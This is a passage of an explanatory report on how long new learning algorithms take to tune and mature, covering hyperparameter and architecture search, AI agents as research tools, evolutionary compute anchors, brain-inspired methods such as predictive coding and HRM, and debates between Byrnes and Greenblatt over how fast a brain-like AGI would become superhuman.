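Finding a missing part, such as the LSTM's forget gate, nearly always takes several rounds, because each attempt depends on how the last one failed.

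### Random search against grids and experts

Researchers were setting records through tuning before anyone had automated it well. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) reports that several recent advances on image benchmarks had come from better configurations of existing techniques, not from new ones. At the time, most researchers tuned by hand, on a grid of evenly spaced values, or by combining the two.

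A grid search wastes trials on settings that don't matter. If only one of two settings affects the result, a 3 × 3 grid uses nine trials to test three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. The waste grows with the number of settings. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that 60 trials on a grid allow only about two values for each of six settings, while 60 random trials test 60 values of each.

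Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, tested this against a large study from 2007. The data sets included handwritten digits that the earlier team had rotated or placed on backgrounds of noise or photographs. For ordinary neural networks, random search over the same ranges as the grid found models that were as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. A harder test used deep belief networks with 32 settings. Compared with a careful search by experts who combined grids with their own judgement, random search did equally well on four of the seven data sets and better on one.

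Bergstra and Bengio also found that only a few settings mattered much on most data sets. Those few differed between data sets, so a researcher could not safely decide in advance which ones to ignore.

Running many trials of a known method also shows a researcher what a normal result looks like. On a task of classifying images of rectangles, the best of 256 trials with random settings reached about 76% accuracy. Bergstra and Bengio wrote that if someone repeated the experiment and their first four trials all scored below 70%, the settings probably wouldn't be the cause. The inventor of a new method has no such record, and so cannot easily tell a bad setting from a programming error or a bad idea.

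### Searching for architectures

Architecture search applies the same approach to network design. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small LSTM to design convolutional networks. For each layer, the LSTM picked the filter height, filter width and number of filters from four options each. This gave 64 possible layers and about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, not counting connections that skip layers. The program trained each proposed network on CIFAR-10 and made the LSTM more likely to repeat the choices behind above-average results.

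The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors, so each processor trained 16 in turn. It took three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). The networks had to be trained in successive rounds because the LSTM learned from earlier results.

The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the closest human design and 3.46% for a version of that design with an extra feature. Zoph and Le still chose by hand where to put the pooling layers, added 40 filters to every layer of the winning design, which had an error rate of 4.47% without them, and tuned its training settings with a small grid search. Their program also designed the recurrent cell that did worse than a retuned LSTM in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

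It was unclear how much the more sophisticated search methods improved on random search. Zoph and Le reported that their method clearly beat it. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) also found an advantage of more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 for the same amount of computation. But Li and Talwalkar, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), thought that random search had not been tested fairly, because one earlier comparison had allowed it a single candidate and another had allowed it eight.

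They added early stopping to the search. Every candidate trains for one pass through the data, the best quarter continue to four passes, the best quarter of those continue to sixteen, and so on. Starting with 256 candidates and taking one of them to 256 passes takes 1,024 passes in total, compared with 65,536 for training all of them fully. They tested more than 300 designs this way in two days on one graphics processor. The table compares the results with the published figures for ENAS, a leading search method at the time.

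| Test | Random search with early stopping | ENAS |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (error) | 2.85% | 2.89% |

Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the ENAS perplexity with the code its developers had released. Their best method, a random search with weights shared among all the candidates, scored 55.5 in one experiment and 56.5 in another that differed only in its random seeds. Most of the differences between rival methods were smaller than this one-point gap. A hand-designed LSTM with a better output layer scored 54.4, better than every cell found by automated search.

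Early stopping is risky because short runs can rank candidates wrongly. Li and Talwalkar trained four finalists for 300 passes and found them within 0.2 points of one another. After 3,600 passes, the network that had been last ranked second, and one that had tied for second ranked last. Early stopping could likewise reject a new method that learns slowly at first but would end up ahead.

The computing time needed for architecture search fell very quickly. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) describes a search that took less than four hours on one graphics processor and found a network with an error of 2.82%. Zoph and Le had needed at least 400,000 processor-hours, although on different chips. By then most searches designed one small block that the network repeats, which leaves far fewer choices than designing every layer.

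People had also learned which choices to offer. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* suggests that random search does well at architecture search because years of experiments on a few familiar benchmarks have produced well-tuned search spaces. In the formula, researchers had raised p before the program began. Researchers can't do this for a new kind of algorithm until they have some experience with it.

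### Tuning a small model and copying the settings

The largest models can't be tuned at full size, because each trial would cost as much as training the final model. Tuning a small version and copying its settings to the large one often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained a simple image network with hidden layers of 256 to 8,192 units, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten over that range. Greff and colleagues had found that learning rates carried over between LSTMs of different sizes, but their layer sizes varied only tenfold. When the 2022 team copied settings from a small translation model to a large one in the usual way, the error grew during training instead of shrinking.

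A tiny network with one input, n hidden units and one output shows why. Call the weights into the hidden units U and the weights out of them V. One step of gradient descent adds a multiple θ of U to V, which changes the output by θ times the sum of the squares of U. Each weight in U has a typical size of 1, so the sum is about n. The same learning rate therefore changes the output 32 times as much with 8,192 hidden units as with 256.

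Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 32 would steady the output, but some parts of a larger model, such as the numbers that represent words, would then barely change during training. Yang and colleagues instead scaled each layer's learning rate and starting weights according to its width. In the tiny network, dividing V's learning rate by n cancels the n in the sum. With this scaling, the best settings stayed nearly the same as networks grew.

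They tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, which would train on 300 billion tokens. For the search, they trained a 40-million-weight model 467 times, on 4 or 16 billion tokens each time. Computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the whole search took about 7% of the computation of one full training run. The same 467 runs on the full-size model would have used the computation of 11 full runs.

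The search covered six settings, and 101 of the runs diverged. Only the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights made much difference. By the formula, 467 random trials are enough to find a region that covers about 0.6% of the possibilities, or 8% of the range for each of two settings. The same number of trials would almost certainly have failed if all six settings had each needed to fall within a particular tenth of their range.

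The tuned model beat the published one of the same size on most tests and was comparable to a model twice as large. But the comparison didn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the new model also used a different way of encoding word order and more precise arithmetic. Yang and colleagues had switched to more precise arithmetic because the full-size run kept diverging. Some numbers in the backward pass were too small for the usual 16-bit format, a problem that good settings from a small model do not prevent.

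Several things did not carry over from small models to large ones:

- Dropout and weight decay depend on how much data there is as well as on the size of the model.
- The best scale for the starting weights shifted as networks got deeper.
- The balance between model size and training text, which Kaplan and colleagues misjudged, is a question about scale itself, so a small search with a fixed recipe can't answer it.

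The theory behind the method applies to networks that learn by gradient descent. Someone with a different learning rule would have to work out how its settings should change as the network grows, or find out through expensive failures.

### AI agents as tuners

All of these methods need a person to choose which settings to vary, over what ranges, and how to score the result. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code by themselves, can now do part of this work and can change the program as well as its settings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has some of the most direct measurements, though the company has an interest in the result.

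Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The sped-up code must still pass a fixed set of tests. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

| | Speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3× |
| Skilled human researcher, after 4–8 hours | 4× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 52× |

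Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should expect the same speedup in real training. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more meaningful than the figure of 52. Still, slow code was one of the main obstacles for state-space models, and agents that can write faster code in hours would shorten similar delays for new ideas.

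Agents have also run a whole research project, published by Anthropic in April 2026, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of agents that shared their findings reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, proposing the hypotheses and designing the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale.

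The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore useful for catching mistakes, but at that point they were much worse than a researcher who was on the right track.

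Speeding up coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. Suppose a round of research takes ten days: four to write the code, five to train and one to decide what to try next. If agents write the code ten times faster, the round still takes 6.4 days, which is 1.6 times as fast. If they also halve the training time by making the code more efficient, the round takes 3.9 days, or 2.6 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports the same effect in practice, with human review becoming the bottleneck once Claude was producing more code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

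Agents have shortened each round and made the one-at-a-time search less work. In one case, they tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The search took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. This approach works because every test has a clear result. Agents can start training runs faster, but 3 million runs would still need the same amount of chip time.

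For a new algorithm, the most important case is the one where nothing works yet. Each of Anthropic's examples began with something agents could measure and improve, such as working code that could be timed, a known crash, or a scale with a floor and a ceiling. None began with a method that did no better than chance for unknown reasons. An agent might do well in that case by inspecting the inside of the network, as Glorot and Bengio did, and so turn a joint search into a series of small ones. The experiments did not test this, or whether agents can shorten the time it takes to collect new kinds of training data.

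## What evolution tuned, and how brain-inspired algorithms have fared

Natural selection has searched for the settings of the human brain over the roughly 600 million years since the first nervous systems. If most of that time went into tuning, a brain-like algorithm might also need an enormous amount of tuning. Otherwise, the brain's history is little guide to how long engineers would take to tune one.

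### A search inside a search

Learning is a search within a lifetime, in which experience strengthens some connections between neurons and weakens others. It is nested inside evolution, which searches across generations. A mutation that makes connections change faster, for example, spreads if the animals that carry it leave more offspring. Hannun (2021) divides AI research the same way, comparing supervised and reinforcement learning to learning within a lifetime and architecture research to evolution.

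The genome sets the conditions under which an animal learns. The table lists four of them, with the nearest equivalent in a neural network.

| What evolution set | Example | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Signals from the eyes and ears reach different parts of the cortex | Number of layers and how they connect |
| Learning rules | How much a connection changes when the neurons on both sides of it fire | Backpropagation and the optimiser |
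| Timing of plasticity (when connections can change) | Error signals correct a songbird's practice but go quiet when it sings to a mate | Learning-rate schedule |
| Reward signals | Food and warmth feel good | Error measure or reward function |

An engineer would have to recover all four or find substitutes. The job would be much harder if evolution had also set the strengths of individual connections. Byrnes calls this view "evolution as pretraining" and argues against it in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genome can't wire the mouse's visual cortex to its escape circuit, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome doesn't determine which neurons will come to represent that shape. The mouse therefore has a second, innate visual system in its brainstem. Byrnes calls the innate part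 of the brain the steering subsystem and the rest, more than 90% by volume, the learning subsystem. If he is right, an engineer could start most of the network from random values.

### What the two estimates count

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on these two searches. She estimated when someone could afford to train an AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, using the brain as a guide to how much computation that would take. Two of her estimates correspond to the inner and outer searches.

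| | Lifetime estimate | Evolution estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes | One human brain | About 10²¹ animals at a time, each like a tiny worm |
| Computation per second | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Duration | 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds | About 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Total | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Weight in her forecast | 5% | 10% |

The lifetime total is only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra multiplied this total by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and after a further adjustment her median was about 10²⁸ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

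The evolution total is even less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives it as 10⁴⁵, although Cotra's own calculation gives 10⁴¹. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that she counts only the neurons, when rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world in which the animals live. By his figures, the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. That would add very little to the computation needed to simulate a human brain, but it is 50 million times what is needed to simulate one worm. The total therefore depends heavily on how many animals share a world and how detailed that world is.

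Neither estimate measures how much computation it takes to tune a known algorithm. The lifetime estimate covers one training run by a learner whose settings are already right, so it leaves out the search for those settings. The evolution estimate includes that search, but also the search for the algorithm, starting from the first animals with neurons. It counts every worm that ever lived, though the number of worms depends on the food supply, not on how many trials a search needs. Over the same period, selection was also shaping limbs, lungs and immune systems.

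Suppose one full training run takes 10²⁴ FLOP and the method has six settings, as in the earlier example. Tuning them one at a time, in 174 trials at a hundredth of full size, takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than two lifetimes of human learning. If all six have to be right together, the search takes 3 million full-size trials, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The second search uses almost two million times as much compute as the first, but both totals fall between Cotra's two figures, so we can't tell from her estimates which is more likely.

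Byrnes's estimate is near the bottom of this range. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he guesses that as few as one or two full-length training runs would be enough, along with many smaller studies. His example is GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained at full size only once. But OpenAI already had years of experience with transformers and still misjudged the balance between model size and amount of training text, as Chinchilla later showed.

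He also rejects Cotra's factor of 1,000 as double-counting. He estimates that simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 200 kilowatts, whereas a real brain uses about 20 watts. The estimate in FLOP therefore already includes a 10,000-fold penalty for using computer chips. He thinks the true factor is well below 1, because a program can do the same job without simulating the biology. For example, thirty neurons that pass a wave of activity around a loop might be doing a job that takes one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ).

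That argument is reasonable for a mature program, but Byrnes makes an exception for the earliest, thrown-together versions. Researchers would be using those versions while they searched for the settings, so a penalty could apply when they need the most trials.

### Where evolution differs from engineering

Evolution is a slow way to test a change. A standard result in population genetics is that a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has about a 2% chance of spreading through the population, because the first few carriers' line usually dies out by chance. If the mutation spreads, it takes nearly 3,000 generations to do so in a population of a million, or about 70,000 years for humans. An engineer can test a change to a network by training it several times with the change and several times without, then comparing the average results.

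Selection also acts on whole animals, so a better learning rule can disappear because the animal that had it also had weak lungs. Engineers can measure the size of the signal in each layer, as Glorot and Bengio did, and change one part while keeping everything else fixed. They can also calculate a good starting point before any trials, as HiPPO did for state-space models. And they can save a half-trained network, try several continuations and keep the best one, whereas a child doesn't inherit its parents' learned connections, so every generation starts again.

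Byrnes goes further in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the program that trains an AI, so evolution's counterpart is the engineers who write that program, not an automated search. The Wright brothers likewise borrowed ideas from soaring birds but did not use an evolutionary search to design their aircraft. Byrnes argues that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as an image classifier with millions of weights. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of compute to run but follow a few simple principles, and people invented all the well-known ones.

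GPT-3 is a possible counterexample. It can learn a new task from examples in its input, and gradient descent found that ability without an engineer designing it. Byrnes acknowledges this but doesn't count it, because he doesn't think this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence by itself. Since he wrote the essay, AI agents have started to rewrite training code, which makes it harder to distinguish an engineer's work from an automated search.

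If the algorithm is simple, he argues, evolution took so long because a good learning algorithm produces human abilities only with the right reward signals, enough neurons and the right surroundings, including a culture full of ideas. Early humans had little reason to share ideas before others would listen, or to listen before others shared. A machine could learn from existing books and videos on its first day. So some of evolution's 600 million years passed while conditions that engineers already have were still missing.

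### Settings that work only together

The main counterargument is that evolution may have tuned the brain's settings jointly. Selection acts on the whole animal, so it doesn't favor keeping settings independent of each other. How fast one region should change might depend on how noisy its inputs are, which depends on the age at which another region stops changing. An engineer who knew the learning rule but not these values would have to search for them together.

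The songbird shows how specific such settings can be. In an essay on Byrnes's theory for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone writes that the bird's dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to an older bird's song or moves further from it. The same circuits suppress the error signal when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where they learn associations. Most engineers would start with one learning rate for the whole network, which describes both animals poorly.

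However, evolution could not have found a combination that was useless until the last setting was right, because it works through small changes and each intermediate animal has to survive and breed. Some path of partly working brains therefore leads to the human one, and a search that changes one setting at a time could in principle follow it. But that path went through animals with particular bodies, surroundings and older brain parts, so an engineer who starts somewhere else may not find it.

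Comparisons between species suggest that the basic design tolerates a lot of variation. Byrnes points out that the telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and nearby learning regions, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 77% of certain parrots', 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. He takes this as a sign that flexible behaviour mostly needs a much larger learning system, which would make it easier to scale up a small version. But evolution tuned the settings of each brain separately, so the comparison doesn't show that the same settings work at every size.

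### How many drives a machine would need

Evolution seems to have put the most detail into the brain's reward signals. The *Asterisk* essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. These regions belong largely to the steering subsystem. Reproducing all of that detail would take engineers a very long time.

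Byrnes thinks most of it is unnecessary for general intelligence. His list of what a machine would need has three entries:

- Curiosity. A learner that starts out knowing nothing needs some reason to explore. Later, once it has found that new information is useful, its builders could probably switch the drive off.
- Attention to people, language or technology. With curiosity alone, a machine might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. A program that detects human speech could supply this drive, and Byrnes considers that trivial with today's tools.
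- Signals that help set up the learning system, including error signals and hyperparameters for particular regions.

He excludes social instincts because people who differ widely in them still have general intelligence. His examples include high-functioning sociopaths, people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions.

These cases are good evidence that a machine could do without human social instincts, but not that the rest of the list is short. The third entry could contain most of the settings that evolution tuned, and Byrnes calls his own description of it "unhelpfully vague". He writes that he doesn't really know what belongs on the list. He thinks a competent researcher might get it right after a couple of tries, or it might turn out to be "super hard".

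### Whether existing papers hold the missing details

Byrnes also expects researchers who have the main idea to find many of the missing details in existing neuroscience papers. This is plausible because a measurement is hard to use until someone knows what it measures. Reports that certain dopamine neurons fire when a reward is larger than expected became much more useful once researchers could compare them with reward-prediction error, a quantity from reinforcement learning. Decades of other results could become useful in the same way, and reading them would take far fewer resources than millions of training runs.

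Marblestone is less optimistic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he didn't think the answer would necessarily come from many smart people thinking about the problem. He wants better neuroscience technology first, so that the field can answer the question. In his *Asterisk* essay, he writes that Byrnes's account of how the steering subsystem recognises learned ideas such as "friend" is not fully worked out, and that testing it without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He adds that the necessary mapping projects would probably need more than a few years to produce results.

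His objection in the essay is strongest for social instincts. Byrnes thinks a capable machine can do without them, so the objection bears more on making such a machine safe than on making it work. His objection on the podcast also applies to the learning algorithm. Published neuroscience also leaves out details that a programmer needs. The complete wiring map of the fruit fly brain shows which neurons connect, but not the size of each learning step or what triggers one. Existing papers would probably narrow the ranges that engineers have to search but leave many exact values to trial and error.

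### Predictive coding: 26 years from the first model to 100 layers

Ideas from brain research have often helped networks that learn by backpropagation. Examples include convolutional networks and replay, the brain's way of rehearsing past experience, which DeepMind used in its 2013 system for playing Atari games. Attempts to replace backpropagation with something more like the brain's learning have been much less successful. Predictive coding is one of the longest-running of these attempts.

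Rao and Ballard (1999) proposed in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* that each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the prediction errors. They trained a small model on patches of natural photographs. Some of its units came to respond to short edges, and responded less strongly when an edge continued beyond the area they covered, as some neurons in the visual cortex do. The model was meant to explain neurons and didn't compete with image classifiers. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that a version of the method can closely approximate backpropagation using only information available at each connection.

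A chain with one hidden unit shows how. Suppose the input is 1, both weights are 1 and units simply pass on their total, so the output is 1. The target is 2. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. The network holds the output at 2 and lets the hidden unit move until the squared errors of the two layers add up to as little as possible. The hidden unit settles at 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 in each layer.
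2. Each weight changes in proportion to the error it feeds times the signal that came in along it. That gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first weight and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the second.

Both changes raise the output, and neither connection needed information from elsewhere in the network.

Depth causes problems in the first stage. The error starts at the output and moves back one layer per settling step, so in a 100-layer network the first layer receives no error signal for about a hundred steps. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a pass of backpropagation. The signal also shrinks as it moves back, which is a form of the vanishing gradient problem. If units move a tenth of the way at each step, the signal that first arrives five layers back is only 0.1⁵, or a hundred-thousandth, of the original error. More steps strengthen the signal but require more computation.

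Other brain-inspired learning rules also failed to scale. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested two relatives of predictive coding. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights, and target propagation gives each layer its own target. Both did well on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, with a network that did not share weights between positions, backpropagation's first guess was wrong about 71% of the time, compared with about 93% for feedback alignment and about 98% for the better version of target propagation. In a 2024 benchmark by Luca Pinchetti and colleagues, predictive coding did about as well as backpropagation in shallow convolutional networks but worse in deeper ones.

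In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) then trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers. They extended the theory Yang and colleagues had used to copy settings from small models to large ones, and used it to change how starting weights and learning rates depend on a network's width and depth. The networks trained reliably with little tuning, and the same learning rates worked at different sizes.

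Poor scaling of the starting weights had again made a method seem unable to handle depth. But the fix used mathematics that other researchers had developed for backpropagation only a few years earlier, so it would have been much harder to find in 1999. The tests were also simple classification tasks. Predictive coding was first demonstrated in deep networks 26 years after Rao and Ballard, and it is still not a competitive system.

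Tuning may not be the main reason for the rest of the wait. A rule that approximates backpropagation offers little to people who already have backpropagation, since on ordinary chips it needs extra settling steps to reach about the same result. It would have an advantage on hardware that can update every layer at once using local information, but few people have such hardware. Byrnes expects his hypothetical algorithm to do things that current methods can't, so this record is only weak evidence about it.

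### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins founded the company Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex computes and to build software on the same principles. He theorizes that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects and votes with the others on what the animal is sensing. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, develops open-source software based on this theory. Its first system, Monty, moves a simulated sensor over an object's surface and records what it finds at each location.

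In the project's published tests, Monty has to identify 77 household objects and their orientations. It learns each object from a few views and can add new ones without forgetting the old, which is difficult for ordinary neural networks. But the task suits Monty's design, and Monty has not beaten the best rival on a widely used benchmark. Two decades after Numenta's founding, its approach is still among the ideas that have not become established working systems.

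Hawkins is trying to reproduce only the learning part of the brain. Byrnes, who takes a similar view of the cortex, objects that the cortex has no goals by itself, so someone still has to design a steering subsystem. If that subsystem's drives interact with the learning algorithm's settings, some of the tuning will begin only when someone combines the two parts.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the component that did the work

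In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence seemed to have a success with a brain-inspired model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for detailed computation, modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. It has only 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples per task, without language pretraining. Sapient reported that it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few grids of coloured squares.

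ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested the model that August. It scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which was still impressive for its size. The testers then changed one component at a time. When they replaced the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the model did about as well. Much more of the performance came from a refinement loop, in which the model repeatedly improves its own previous answer, and especially from using that loop during training. The developers had said comparatively little about the loop.

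In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, removed the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one network with 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with HRM's reported 40%. HRM contained a sound idea, but the brain-inspired explanation for its performance emphasized the wrong component. The developers of a truly brain-like system could make the same mistake and spend months tuning a part that contributes nothing.

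## How long a brain-like breakthrough would take to become a working system

Byrnes has estimated several times how long it would take to turn the brain's learning algorithm into a working machine. His estimates range from no time at all to almost ten years, mainly because he measures between different start and end points.

### What each estimate measures

| Estimate | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Length |
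|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Researchers understand the algorithm | Industry widely uses tested, efficient systems to train it | 3–6 years for software, chips and skills |
| 2025 | The algorithm does something impressive that points towards general intelligence | It becomes superintelligent | 0–2 years, with 0–30 person-years of research |
| 2026 edition of his introductory series | Researchers have a complete specification of the algorithm | They have debugged it, scaled it up and trained it | "only a couple years" |

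In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes based his 2021 estimate on the seven years from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. TensorFlow, PyTorch and Google's first neural network chip appeared during that time. A new algorithm might need new versions of such tools, but the experts, the servers and the willingness to spend millions of dollars on one training run would carry over. He therefore shortened the seven years to between three and six. He thought it plausible, meaning a probability above about 25%, that the whole process would take less than ten years.

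AlexNet is an odd starting point for that estimate because researchers already understood backpropagation by then. The best-known paper on the method was 26 years old in 2012, when AlexNet became backpropagation's first spectacular success. The seven years are better evidence about the time that follows a breakthrough result, which is the interval Byrnes estimated in 2025.

*Foom & Doom 1* puts that later interval at two years "on the high side". At the low end, a single training run could take the algorithm past both thresholds within a week. Thirty person-years of work would take 15 people two years, or 120 people three months. *Foom & Doom 1* says that in *AI 2027*, a scenario about language models, people and AI systems put millions of person-years into closing the same gap.

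The three estimates are compatible because the 2025 estimate covers what happens after maturation, while the other two cover part of maturation itself. Maturation time ends when a method matches the best alternative, and Byrnes's "impressive" stage begins when the algorithm does things language models can't. He expects people to make the algorithm fast and parallel while it still handles only toy problems, so most of the "couple years" of debugging in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* would come before the period the 2025 estimate covers. None of the three includes the time it takes to discover the algorithm. Byrnes guesses, with little confidence, that a superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

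### Why Byrnes expects a short last stage

Byrnes's main reason is that he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core. He adds that the brain, unlike a language model, doesn't depend on imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained without grammatical text would not start producing grammar. Byrnes argues that a learner able to reach human understanding on its own could go further with a little more research and training time.

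He also guesses that a machine with human-level ability at human speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and that training it would take about 1,000 times less computation than training the language models of 2022. Training GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In a footnote he assumes that researchers would really use something like ten NVIDIA H100 chips, and he expects a training run on those to take a couple of weeks.

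These guesses roughly agree. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs achieve about 40% of peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip. At that speed, ten chips would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks, a quarter of the other figure. But both guesses depend on Byrnes's view of which computations the brain performs, and nobody can check it until someone builds the system.

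He also can't see what would slow the last stage down. An obstacle would have to let the algorithm do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Once the algorithm works, its developers could add more simulated neurons, run it faster, copy it, merge what the copies learn and strengthen its curiosity. If they got stuck on a detail, he expects the existing neuroscience literature to help.

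Some of the older cases support Byrnes, because the obstacles came before the first competitive system, as he would expect. Bad starting weights kept deep networks from doing anything impressive, and the missing forget gate made the LSTM fail on continuous streams long before it won any contests. The transformer is a counterexample. It beat its rivals immediately, but reaching GPT-3 took three more years of growth in computing power, training text and spending. Byrnes's answer depends on his guess that a brain-like learner needs little of any of these.

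### What happened in Go

Byrnes compares a brain-like learner to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. He writes that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little. DeepMind's systems allow a test of this claim.

| System | Date | Training for Go | Result |
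|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | October 2015 | About a month on 50 graphics processors, starting with 30 million positions from human games | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | Human games, then self-play | Beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3 days of self-play, or 40 days for a larger network | The 3-day version beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and the 40-day version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
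| AlphaZero | December 2017 | 13 days of self-play in the version DeepMind published in full a year later | Also beat the strongest chess and shogi programs |

Byrnes is right about individual training runs. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt reads AlphaGo Zero's progress off its published learning curve, which uses Elo ratings, a measure of skill based on players' results against one another. After 15 hours the program was at about 2,400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human. After 40 hours it was at about 4,000, somewhat better than the best human, so it had crossed the professional range in about a day.

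The dates also fit his two-year limit. DeepMind took five months to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol, and another 19 months to produce a program that learned without human games and beat all the earlier versions, for a total of two years.

The years before 2015 fit less well. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo later used, made Go programs much stronger from 2006, but around 2013 the best of them still needed a head start of about four stones to beat professionals. A chess program first played in amateur tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Greenblatt also says that programs took many years to pass through the human range in both games.

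Byrnes answers that the older Go programs correspond to language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new algorithm. Greenblatt objects that, by this analogy, language models would be doing a substantial share of human work before the new method arrived, and the new method would use enormous amounts of computation, as AlphaZero did when it generated its games on 5,000 of Google's chips. That would be quite unlike a small group working with a few chips.

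AlphaGo was also a hybrid. Its first version learned from human games, and DeepMind stopped using them only after the program was superhuman. Greenblatt expects a brain-like algorithm to follow the same order, with imitation first and pure learning later.

### How much computation the human range takes

Greenblatt also estimates how much more computation a program needs to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. He places a skilled Go player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's learning curve and DeepMind's other results that ten times as much computation adds 2 to 4 standard deviations, so crossing the gap takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much.

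He expects slower gains for AI systems that match the best people, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held across the whole gap of 5.5 standard deviations, closing it would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times as much computation.

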